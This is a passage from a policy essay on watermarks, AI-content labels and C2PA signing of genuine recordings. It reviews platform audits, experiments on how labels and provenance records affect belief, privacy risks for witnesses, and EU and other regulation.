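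The person then posts the picture. The signed record can show which tool made the file and when, but it may be lost when people upload, download or convert the file. The watermark holds less information but survives more of this handling. The platform has to look for these signals, and many platforms also ask users to declare AI content. If the platform finds a signal, it still has to show a label that viewers notice. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 Europeans and Americans for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Many participants had not noticed AI labels, even on platforms that used them.

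The losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of deceptive images come from generators that add marks and 80 percent of those marks survive sharing. Platforms then label half of the images whose marks survive, and 70 percent of viewers notice the label. Viewers would notice a label in only about 17 percent of their encounters with deceptive images, even though every step works at least half the time.

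### Where the chain breaks

Some generators add no mark. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's detector recognises only marks from Google and its partners, which excludes most open-source models. People can also remove marks from synthetic files or forge them on genuine ones.

Even images and videos made with large companies' AI tools often reach viewers without a label. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos across five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

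These were fairly easy cases, because the material came from three companies that have promised to make their output identifiable. Platforms probably do worse with fakes made by people who want to avoid a label.

Part of the problem is that companies do not all use the same signals. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta AI marks its pictures as synthetic in a different metadata field and did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, although Meta helps to run the group behind that standard. Companies could fix this sort of failure without new technology.

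Disclosure may be even less reliable in advertisements. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Its software flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, and only 2 of them disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Some of the flags could be mistakes, and the company benefits from making the problem look large, but nearly every flag would have to be wrong for disclosure to be common. Meta had supposedly made disclosure on advertisements mandatory and automatic from 1 June, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

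Platforms have changed their rules since the March audit. By August, TikTok had labelled more than three billion videos. On 2 December, Instagram and Facebook announced that users must label realistic AI content and that undisclosed posts will reach fewer people, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new users. It is too early to know how well Meta will enforce the rule. The rule also does not reduce the reach of labelled fakes, so any protection from them depends on how viewers react to the label.

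Phone calls and private video calls, like the one in the Arup fraud, usually carry no label. OpenAI's audio watermark might help an investigator who has a recording of such a call, but it would not help a frightened parent still on the call, who would have to record the caller, upload the file and wait for the result.

### Public detectors

Google opened a standalone SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, so anyone can now check a file for the watermark directly (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People could already ask Google's Gemini chatbot to look for it. The new detector covers four companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Rijo (2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models will follow "soon", according to Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands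 globally*).

Google said in October that 180 billion images and videos carried SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The total was 100 billion in May (Google, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*), so it grew by more than half a billion files a day.

People check only a tiny fraction of watermarked files. Google's services handle just over 1 million checks a day, or about one for every 500 newly marked files, and many of the checked files have no mark. Use is growing, since the total number of checks by May was only 50 million, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. Still, most viewers will probably benefit from watermarks only if a platform or fact-checker checks files for them.

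Fact-checkers use these tools, as Lead Stories did with the video of the bear cub. In September 2026, the verification team at the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, compared several of them. The team found that OpenAI's Verify tool accepted images and audio but not video, so journalists sometimes uploaded a still from a clip (EBU, 2026). Meta and TikTok also have detectors, each designed for its own company's material. A journalist with a clip of unknown origin may therefore have to try several tools.

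Not all of these detectors work well. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that generate synthetic media. Seven companies appeared to have none. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after routine editing.

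Finding a watermark is much more informative than finding none. According to OpenAI, a mark detected by its tool indicates that the file came from an OpenAI product. The mark doesn't show who made the file or whether the scene is false. If the tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because the file could have come from another company's generator or lost its mark.

### Do labels reduce belief in fakes?

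The largest published experiments on labelled images tested only misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

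Every label reduced belief. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. A label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. If half of all viewers would believe a claim without a label, roughly 44, 39 and 37 percent would believe it with these labels, so most of the people who would have been deceived still would be.

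Labels had less effect on what people said they would do with a post. On average, they lowered stated willingness to share it by 0.15 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.11 in the other, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect. *Labeling Synthetic Content* tested ten label designs on 911 participants, who trusted some labels more than others but liked, commented and shared about as much whichever label they saw. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels were clearer and more trusted but did not reduce engagement. A plain AI label therefore probably won't do much to stop a fake spreading.

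### What happens to unlabelled images?

Since many AI images carry no label, the effect of labels on the unlabeled posts in a feed may matter as much as their effect on the labeled ones. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested both effects on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and six with real news photographs, and judged whether the events had happened. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI pictures were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

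An "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label had about the same effect. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100). This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth the size of the labels' effect on the pictures that carried them.

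The rise in belief is harmful only when the unlabelled picture is fake. When the picture is genuine, the rise offsets some of the doubt that fakes create. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024 and ratings of unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011. The smaller increase could be chance, and so could the difference between the two, so these results don't establish that labels mainly help genuine pictures.

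Each label lowered the rating of a fake by about 0.09 points, while the presence of labels raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019 points overall. At those rates, average belief in fakes would fall if a platform labelled more than roughly 17 percent of them. Instagram labelled 14 percent in the March audit, and the other platforms were well above the threshold. The calculation assumes that this implied authenticity effect stays the same however rare labels are, but the effect would probably be weaker if people hardly ever saw one. It also counts every fake equally, although the most harmful fakes may be the least likely to be labelled.

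Larger experiments suggest the effect is real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

*It Works When It Works* found that seeing labelled AI images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later, unlabelled ones. It attributes this to two effects that cancelled out. The labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but they also made people more sceptical in general. That scepticism fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that people doubted genuine videos more after watching AI videos that carried a disclosure. A label can reassure viewers that fakes are marked and also remind them how many fakes there are. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much AI content they already expected.

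### Labels and true claims

An AI label marks a picture as AI-generated, but viewers usually want to know whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to study how people connect a picture's origin with a claim's truth. Participants judged 24 posts that paired real or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims. One post paired an AI picture of a giant octopus on a beach with a false caption. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on every AI picture, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

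The table compares the groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

| Picture | Claim | Belief in the claim when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Lower |
| AI-generated | True | Lower |
| Real | False | Higher |
| Real | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Labels worked as intended on false claims with AI pictures, but only slightly. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 percent of these claims when the picture was labeled and 82.1 percent when it wasn't, a difference of about one judgment in 36.

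With labels, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones across all the posts. Their average discernment (d′) fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely statistically significant drop. Höltervennhoff says in Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". However, the survey found no change in participants' overall tendency to answer "false". Labels seem to have made people more cautious about labelled posts and less cautious about unlabelled ones.

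That shift is a problem because old or misleadingly captioned photographs remain a common form of deception. Labels elsewhere in the feed might make these photographs more convincing, and might do the same for real footage taken out of context, like the Ukraine video that Hameleers and van der Meer tested.

In several experiments, AI labels made people believe true claims less. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels made people less likely to believe posts with AI images, and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found something similar for text in a study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated labelled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them, because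 they assumed that AI had done all the work. *It Works When It Works* is the exception, since its labels changed people's views of who had made a picture but not of whether the post was true.

This probably does little harm to the news media for now, because most news agencies do not illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to write their own true captions for AI images because they couldn't find enough real examples. The harm would grow if publishers used such pictures more, unless readers also got used to them and stopped treating the label as a warning.

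Wrong labels on genuine pictures could do more damage. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with the vaguer "AI Info" after users complained that it appeared on real photographs. People seem to expect such mistakes. In the survey group whose labels were all correct, 49 percent thought some real pictures carried an AI label, though the question may have suggested this to them. Even so, 76 percent of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

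### The deepfake confession

Labels may fail even when people believe them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a warning much more noticeable than a small label. In two experiments, Americans watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitted taking a bribe. In a third, people in Britain watched a deepfake in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating a burger. Some participants first read that the video was a deepfake, and some in the second experiment read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Others watched a real recording of an actor speaking the same lines.

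The table shows the percentage of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86 | 63 | 47 |
| Official, real recording | 90 | 82 | 66 |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88 | Not tested | 56 |
| Influencer, real recording | 83 | Not tested | 79 |

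When background noise hid the official's confession, 10 percent thought he was guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Many viewers who remained convinced had believed the warning. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

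This probably overestimates how much a known fake would influence people outside the experiment. The official existed only in a story, and some participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that film audiences don't decide a character is innocent just because the film is fiction. Participants also knew almost nothing else about the official, and most groups had fewer than 60 people. But the result fits the evidence that deepfakes can damage politicians' reputations even when viewers find the fakes hard to believe.

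Giving viewers more reasons for doubt might not help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* concerns a deepfake witness who accuses someone else of a crime. According to its title, undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

Warnings also affected how viewers judged real recordings. The general reminder made viewers less sure that the official in the real video was guilty, although it did not make them noticeably more likely to call the video a deepfake. Falsely telling viewers that the real video was a deepfake persuaded some of them, but the same false statement had no clear effect in the influencer experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings. Their results also suggest that a platform that wrongly labels a real video a deepfake could give a guilty person much of the benefit they would seek from a false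 denial.

### Which deceptions can labels reach?

A label is most likely to prevent direct deception when the fake is public, comes from a generator that adds marks, and does harm because people believe the picture itself. The fake picture of the escaped wolf in Daejeon may have been such a case. Officials and news agencies acted on a public picture and had time to check it, so a visible label or a positive result from a detector might have stopped officials from moving the search. Most viewers ignore labels, but only one person on the search team would have needed to notice this one.

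Watermarks could also help with investment scams that begin with a deepfake advertisement, even if viewers never see a label. The platform takes money for the advertisement and can scan it for a watermark before anyone sees it. It could then reject a fraudulent advertisement, which would protect people far better than a notice that lowers belief by a fraction of a standard deviation.

A label would do less about an invented political scandal, because a liar can spread the same story in writing, and it would do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. It can't reach private calls.

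### Does a missing mark show that a recording is genuine?

A missing mark would be good evidence of authenticity only if nearly all fakes of that kind carried one. A viewer might think a war video has a 70 percent chance of being genuine. If detectors would find a mark in 90 percent of fake war videos, finding none should raise her estimate to 96 percent. If they would find one in only 5 percent, because propagandists choose other tools, her estimate should rise only to 71 percent. We can't tell from the 180 billion marked files which detection rate is closer to the truth, since most were probably never meant to deceive anyone.

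Watermarks are a weak answer to the liar's dividend. A politician who falsely calls a recording AI-generated does not have to name the generator, so a negative result from Google's or OpenAI's detector does not disprove the claim. The result would be more useful if the politician named a product that reliably marks its output, but a careful liar would avoid naming one.

A watermark can appear on a picture of a real event. SynthID also marks content altered with Google's AI tools, so a photographer who used one to tidy the background of a genuine photograph might leave a mark in it. Someone who wanted to dismiss the photograph could then point to the watermark. Google's detector can identify which regions of a partly edited image carry the watermark, which would help a fact-checker show that the edit left the important part alone. A label saying only "AI-generated" would not show which parts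 were edited.

Labels do somewhat more for genuine material in ordinary feeds, where nobody is disputing a particular recording. If Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimate for real photographs is right, labelling some fakes makes people slightly more willing to believe photographs of real events. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no clear gain for true claims with real pictures, and *It Works When It Works* suggests that frequent labels also make people more suspicious. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show which effect would be larger after months of seeing labels every day.

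## What does signing genuine recordings do to each harm?

A missing watermark proves little, so anyone who wants people to believe a genuine recording needs evidence of where it came from. Signed provenance can supply some of that evidence. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. AI companies now use it to mark synthetic files, but it grew partly out of a Microsoft project to certify authentic news.

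### How one photograph gets its record

Suppose a news agency photographer takes a picture of a riot with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. It adds statements about when and how it took the picture, then signs the package with a secret key stored inside the camera.
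2. The photographer crops the picture and lightens the shadows. Her editing software lists both changes, computes a new hash for the edited version and signs a new entry, keeping the camera's entry underneath.
3. A newspaper adds a credit and deletes the exact location from the record to protect someone in the picture. It then signs the file as the publisher.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature against the newspaper's certificate, a digital document that ties a key to its owner, and checks that it recognises the certificate's issuer.

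If someone edits a signed recording to change the words on a rioter's placard, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. A screenshot has no record at all, and C2PA acknowledges that its standard can't stop people from removing a whole record.

A valid result means that the holder of a particular key signed the file and nobody has changed the protected parts since. It doesn't mean the riot was real. The photographer could have paid people to pose, or pointed her camera at a screen showing a fake, and the newspaper could have written a false caption. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. According to C2PA, that signer may be a device or service, and may be anonymous or use a pseudonym.

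In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that approved checking tools sometimes disagree about the same file and that some records stopped validating within months. They therefore advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

Young and colleagues are more optimistic, but they don't think a conventional camera that works offline can provide high-confidence results, because its signing process is too easy to tamper with. They want manufacturers to keep the signing process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. They also recommend pairing the signed record with a watermark that carries an identification number. If a platform strips the record, software could use the number to find a copy stored online.

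### How much content has a usable record?

Photographers can already buy the equipment. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among the products that support C2PA. According to IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025), Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support it, and it attaches the record to the footage as it films.

Newsrooms have been slower, and the BBC has tried Content Credentials in a small number of public articles. In June 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to act first. The article also criticized the rollout because people had plenty of tools for reading the records but hardly any photographs that contained them.

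The best available count supports that complaint. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* covers 6,845 images that the standards body collected from websites, many of them news sites, up to 1 July 2026. Only 15 images had a C2PA record, and 13 of them, or about one in 530 of all the images, had a valid one. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website's servers compress a picture again.

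Even fewer of the records seem to have come from cameras. OpenAI signed six of the 15 files, the IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None of the signers is a camera maker, though a file signed by Adobe could also contain an earlier entry from a camera. The sample is too small to give a precise share, but it would have to be very unrepresentative for signed photographs to be common.

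The count doesn't cover social networks, and the nearest figure for them is for AI content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which 61 percent of test uploads with standard AI provenance signals received a label. The platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload. They would probably strip a genuine photograph's record too, leaving viewers with nothing to inspect unless the platform displayed that record.

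### What viewers make of the records

An early experiment found that C2PA displays can backfire on honest material. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rate them again with provenance records attached. About half saw only intact records, while the others also saw some that the software flagged as incomplete or invalid.

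The table shows how much the average ratings changed on a five-point scale. In "honest" posts, the picture or video really supported the post's claim.

| Record shown | Trust in honest posts | Belief in honest posts | Trust in misleading posts | Belief in misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, all records in the feed intact | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Intact, some records in the feed faulty | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
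| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

An intact record helped honest posts only when other posts in the feed had faulty records, since the increases in the first row could be due to chance. Faulty records hurt posts far more than intact ones helped them. Participants seem to have treated a problem with the record as a problem with the story, although a website can break an honest photograph's record just by compressing the image. Each kind of fault appeared on only two posts, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to other material.

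Combining these results with the IPTC count suggests roughly how large the risk is. If 13 of 15 honest pictures gained 0.19 points of trust and the two with faulty records lost 1.14, the average gain would be only about 0.01 points. Fifteen files are far too few for a reliable failure rate, but the calculation shows that even occasional faults could cancel most of the benefit. Platforms could avoid much of this damage by hiding records that fail for innocent reasons. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results.

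The experiment probably overstates how well signing works against fakes. Belief in posts that combined several pictures fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points because the record revealed the editing. But a real forger is unlikely to leave an accurate list of edits attached, and can remove it by taking a screenshot.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study, and its results are more encouraging for publishers. It surveyed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in autumn 2024. Participants saw previews of news articles with no provenance information, a Content Credentials logo, details of the picture's source, or a full record of its checking and editing. On a seven-point scale, the logo raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points, the source details by 0.29 and the full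 record by 0.50. That last increase is about half the gap in trust between the high-trust outlets, such as BBC News, and the low-trust ones, such as *The Sun*.

These gains don't show that viewers became better at telling true from false. Trattner and colleagues left out AI-generated images, so participants had no fakes to reject. The low-trust outlets gained slightly more from the records than the high-trust ones. Participants also rated pictures with detailed records as fairer and less biased, though a date, a location and a list of edits can't establish either. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true, and a dishonest publisher could benefit from that mistake.

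LeeYouk's experiment suggests that viewers can sometimes judge a disclosure separately from what the picture shows. It tested a social feed in which creators explain how and why they used AI, mark the generated parts of a picture and build a public history of disclosures. Fifteen viewers each examined nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the disclosures to judge the posts, but viewers who thought well of a disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, since a creator can be open about her methods and still mislead people about the war. However, the study was small, and its disclosures were the creators' own declarations, not signed records from cameras.

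Many people may never open a provenance record. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision while they looked at AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' AI labels and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments. The blind and low-vision participants depended mainly on sound and screen readers, which often handled the labels badly. Content Credentials are usually marked with a small "CR" logo, so they could have the same problem and leave blind viewers with fewer ways to check a recording than sighted viewers have.

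### Witnesses whose recordings are unsigned

The main objection to signing is that it could hurt people who can't or won't sign. Once most genuine recordings are signed, a missing signature becomes a reason for suspicion, as the earlier arithmetic showed. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) warns that people could come to trust one journalist's picture and doubt another's only because the second lacked the right tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it has no cryptographic record. If platforms demanded provenance information that could expose people who criticise the powerful, those critics might have to choose between reaching an audience and staying safe.

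The people most likely to lose from signing are often those whose recordings matter most. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone has no signing hardware. Even a newer phone may lack a secure enclave, which would give its record a lower security level. *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, lists the cost of compatible tools as one barrier that could exclude marginalised people. C2PA also notes that systems of accreditation and trust already favour professionals over community reporters. Sam Gregory of WITNESS similarly said that people documenting the war in Ukraine and other conflicts "have the most to gain and the most to lose" (Gregory, in The Hill).

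Universal signing would not be a realistic solution because some genuine recordings will always be unsigned. WITNESS points out that older recordings have no signatures and that people can use open-source AI tools without following provenance rules.

This is mostly a worry about the future. Only about one web image in 500 now has a valid record, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. But particular kinds of unsigned material could become suspect much sooner. If the large news agencies signed all their war footage, for example, editors might start to doubt unsigned war footage while most holiday photographs still had no record.

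The experiments don't yet show how large the penalty would be. Feng and colleagues tested incomplete and invalid records, which look like warnings, whereas an unsigned post in an ordinary feed would just lack a logo. A better test would vary the share of genuine recordings that are signed and measure whether trust in the unsigned ones falls as that share rises.

### Can a witness sign without revealing her name?

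C2PA's supporters answer part of the objection by saying signing need not reveal anyone's identity. The standard allows anonymous and pseudonymous signatures and lets people delete sensitive details from a record. According to the World Privacy Forum, a research group, it also calls on companies to make signing optional, but the group warns that products may override this guidance. In *Potentially systematic provenance and authenticity infrastructure* (2022), WITNESS welcomed the privacy features in the first version of the standard but was already asking what would happen to people without access to the standard.

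However, if trust in a recording depends on trust in its signer, an anonymous signature gives viewers little to rely on. A device signature can still indicate that a particular camera model took the picture, which may be enough to counter a claim that AI made it.

In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a stronger solution for a photographer documenting abuses by a hostile government. She could prove that she works for an agency such as Reuters without revealing which of its photographers she is. Even the agency could not identify her, so no court could force it to. Microsoft has released a prototype of the most private of these techniques. This technique could protect professional photographers well, but a bystander has no agency to vouch for her.

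WITNESS's July 2026 report on surveillance risks shows how people could expose themselves by accident. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one of its scenarios, in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name while installing editing software. The software adds her name to every file by default, and the option to turn this off is in a settings panel she has never opened. When she anonymously sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, the file still contains her name.

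Deleting the name would not always be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its staff's names from footage shot in a war zone, but the footage still identifies the signing tool. The organisation has published other videos under its own name using the same tool, and few people in the region use it, so a government can work out who filmed the footage. Checking a record can also expose the viewer, because some software contacts an outside server that could log who checked which file, when and from where. Protecting the viewer's privacy conflicts with security. C2PA makes checking for cancelled certificates optional for privacy reasons, a choice Golaszewski and colleagues consider a mistake.

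These scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often such exposure happens. They are still good reasons to leave identity out by default, since a photographer can add her name later but can't remove it from files she has already sent. A government could also require identification without any change to the standard, and no privacy setting would protect a journalist from that. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* quotes Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report, calling provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" that needs safeguards, and WITNESS does not conclude that signing should stop. It had earlier advised that records should describe how someone made a recording, not who made it.

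Witnesses who never signed a recording can give the original file to a newsroom or a human rights archive, which can sign it on arrival, since C2PA lets people add a record to existing media. The signature would show that nobody changed the file after it was received, though not that it was genuine before then. An early deposit is therefore more useful, particularly if it happens before anyone has a motive to alter the file. Investigators can also look for a second recording from another angle, match the buildings in the background or interview people who were there.

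WITNESS argues that people should treat provenance as one marker of authenticity among several, and should not automatically discredit recordings that lack it. Courts and platforms can adopt that as a rule. Ordinary viewers will be harder to persuade, since their suspicion of unsigned recordings would be reasonable.

### False denials

Signing does most against the liar's dividend when the disputed recording has a signature and the audience trusts the signer. Suppose an independent news agency's camera had signed its footage of Netanyahu's press briefing in March 2026. Anyone could have checked that the footage came from that camera and nobody had altered it. Anyone still calling it fake would have had to claim that the agency was lying, that someone had stolen its key or that the man at the podium was an impostor. Such claims are harder to make casually than "it's AI", and investigators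 can look into them. A signature from Netanyahu's own office would have helped much less, because the people who doubted the video also distrusted him.

Researchers still need to test whether a valid signature persuades people that a recording is genuine after a politician falsely calls it a deepfake. They could show participants the recording and the politician's claim, then reveal the signature to half of them. Partisans might reject the recording anyway, as many did with genuine videos that embarrassed their own side.

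A signature would probably help more in a court or a newsroom, where people have a duty to examine it. If investigators could quickly confirm the origin of most videos, they would have more time for the rest. But powerful people have the strongest reason to deny secret recordings, leaks and bystander videos, and the people who make those recordings often have good reason not to sign them.

### Fakes sent to people who expect no signature

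Signing does much less against direct deception. The Arup employee expected to see familiar faces on a video call, not a signature, so a missing signature would not have raised alarm. Nor would it alarm a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone. Officials in Daejeon had no reason to expect a signature on the wolf picture, since almost no photographs from the public would have had one.

For signing to expose these fakes, people would have to treat a missing signature as a warning. A policy that encourages the public to distrust unsigned recordings in general would also hurt honest witnesses, such as a bystander whose phone is too old to sign.

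The conflict is much smaller in closed channels where everyone can sign. A company could reject any payment instruction without a valid signature, and an election office could sign every announcement, without casting doubt on anyone's video of a protest. Ferrara recommends starting with such material, including official announcements, election information, evidence and financial authorisations, and accepting that the rest of the internet will remain noisy. Requiring signed payment instructions might have stopped the Arup transfers, if the employee could not make an exception for a secret deal.

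### General trust and the effort of checking

Trattner and colleagues' results suggest that publishers could recover some trust by displaying full records. But participants gave their ratings right after seeing prominent labels, so the gain might be smaller on a real news site or fade as readers got used to the labels.

Signing could also reduce epistemic fatigue if software did the checking and showed a result people could understand at a glance. Participants in Feng and colleagues' experiment asked for quicker ways to judge credibility. In the later study, the full record raised trust the most but was also the longest to read. The logo alone raised trust only a little, and not at all in the United States.

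## Which harm should drive provenance and watermarking policy?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between direct deception and trust erosion. Their stated aims often cover both, but most duties now in force require companies to mark synthetic media. Few help someone convince others that a genuine recording is real.

### What the EU law aims at

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. *Recital 133*, part of the Act's opening statement of reasons, justifies marking AI output by citing AI's effect on "integrity and trust in the information ecosystem". The same sentence lists misinformation, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, without ranking them against the loss of trust. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) takes the rules' purpose to be restoring trust in digital content, while the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on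 marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) mentions deception and manipulation but not trust.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) connect the two aims on the reasoning that marks should help people distinguish AI content from other content, and so increase their trust in what they find. The evidence for that increase in trust is weak. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, labels on some AI pictures made people only slightly more willing to believe real photographs.

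The duties are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in the output and give people a way to detect them. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use those systems, must disclose a deepfake by the time someone first sees or hears it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

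Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period probably covered most of the generators people used this autumn, so it is too early to tell whether the law has reduced the number of unmarked fakes. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark output.

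Article 50 leaves some large gaps. Private individuals don't have to label deepfakes they post on social media. In the EU, the man who posted the picture of the escaped wolf would probably have had no duty to label it, although the company behind the generator would have had to mark it. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under the Act either. The Commission encourages them to keep the marks and show them to users, but in the audits of 2025 and 2026 labelling often failed at this step. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that it is unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it.

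The Act also does nothing to authenticate genuine recordings. The Commission's guidelines exclude plain recordings of the physical world from the marking duty, and providers don't have to keep a file's full history.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific steps for meeting the duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers who sign it must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. They must generally offer free detection, and they have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. If they do, a journalist with an unknown clip may no longer have to try each company's tool in turn. Deployers who sign must show an "AI" icon or equivalent label on visual deepfakes and play a short spoken disclaimer at the start of audio ones.

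By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The list does not include Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs or the companies behind Grok, Kling and Seedance. Companies that offer their systems in the EU must still obey the law, but can do so without signing. Reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study missed more than half of the crisis videos made with Kling and Seedance, so viewers especially need marks on those generators' output.

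### China, India and California

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require generators to add hidden labels to a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels too. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when it identifies a file as synthetic. They must also say that content "might" be synthetic if only the user has declared it, and that it is "suspected" of being synthetic if the platform has found other traces of AI.

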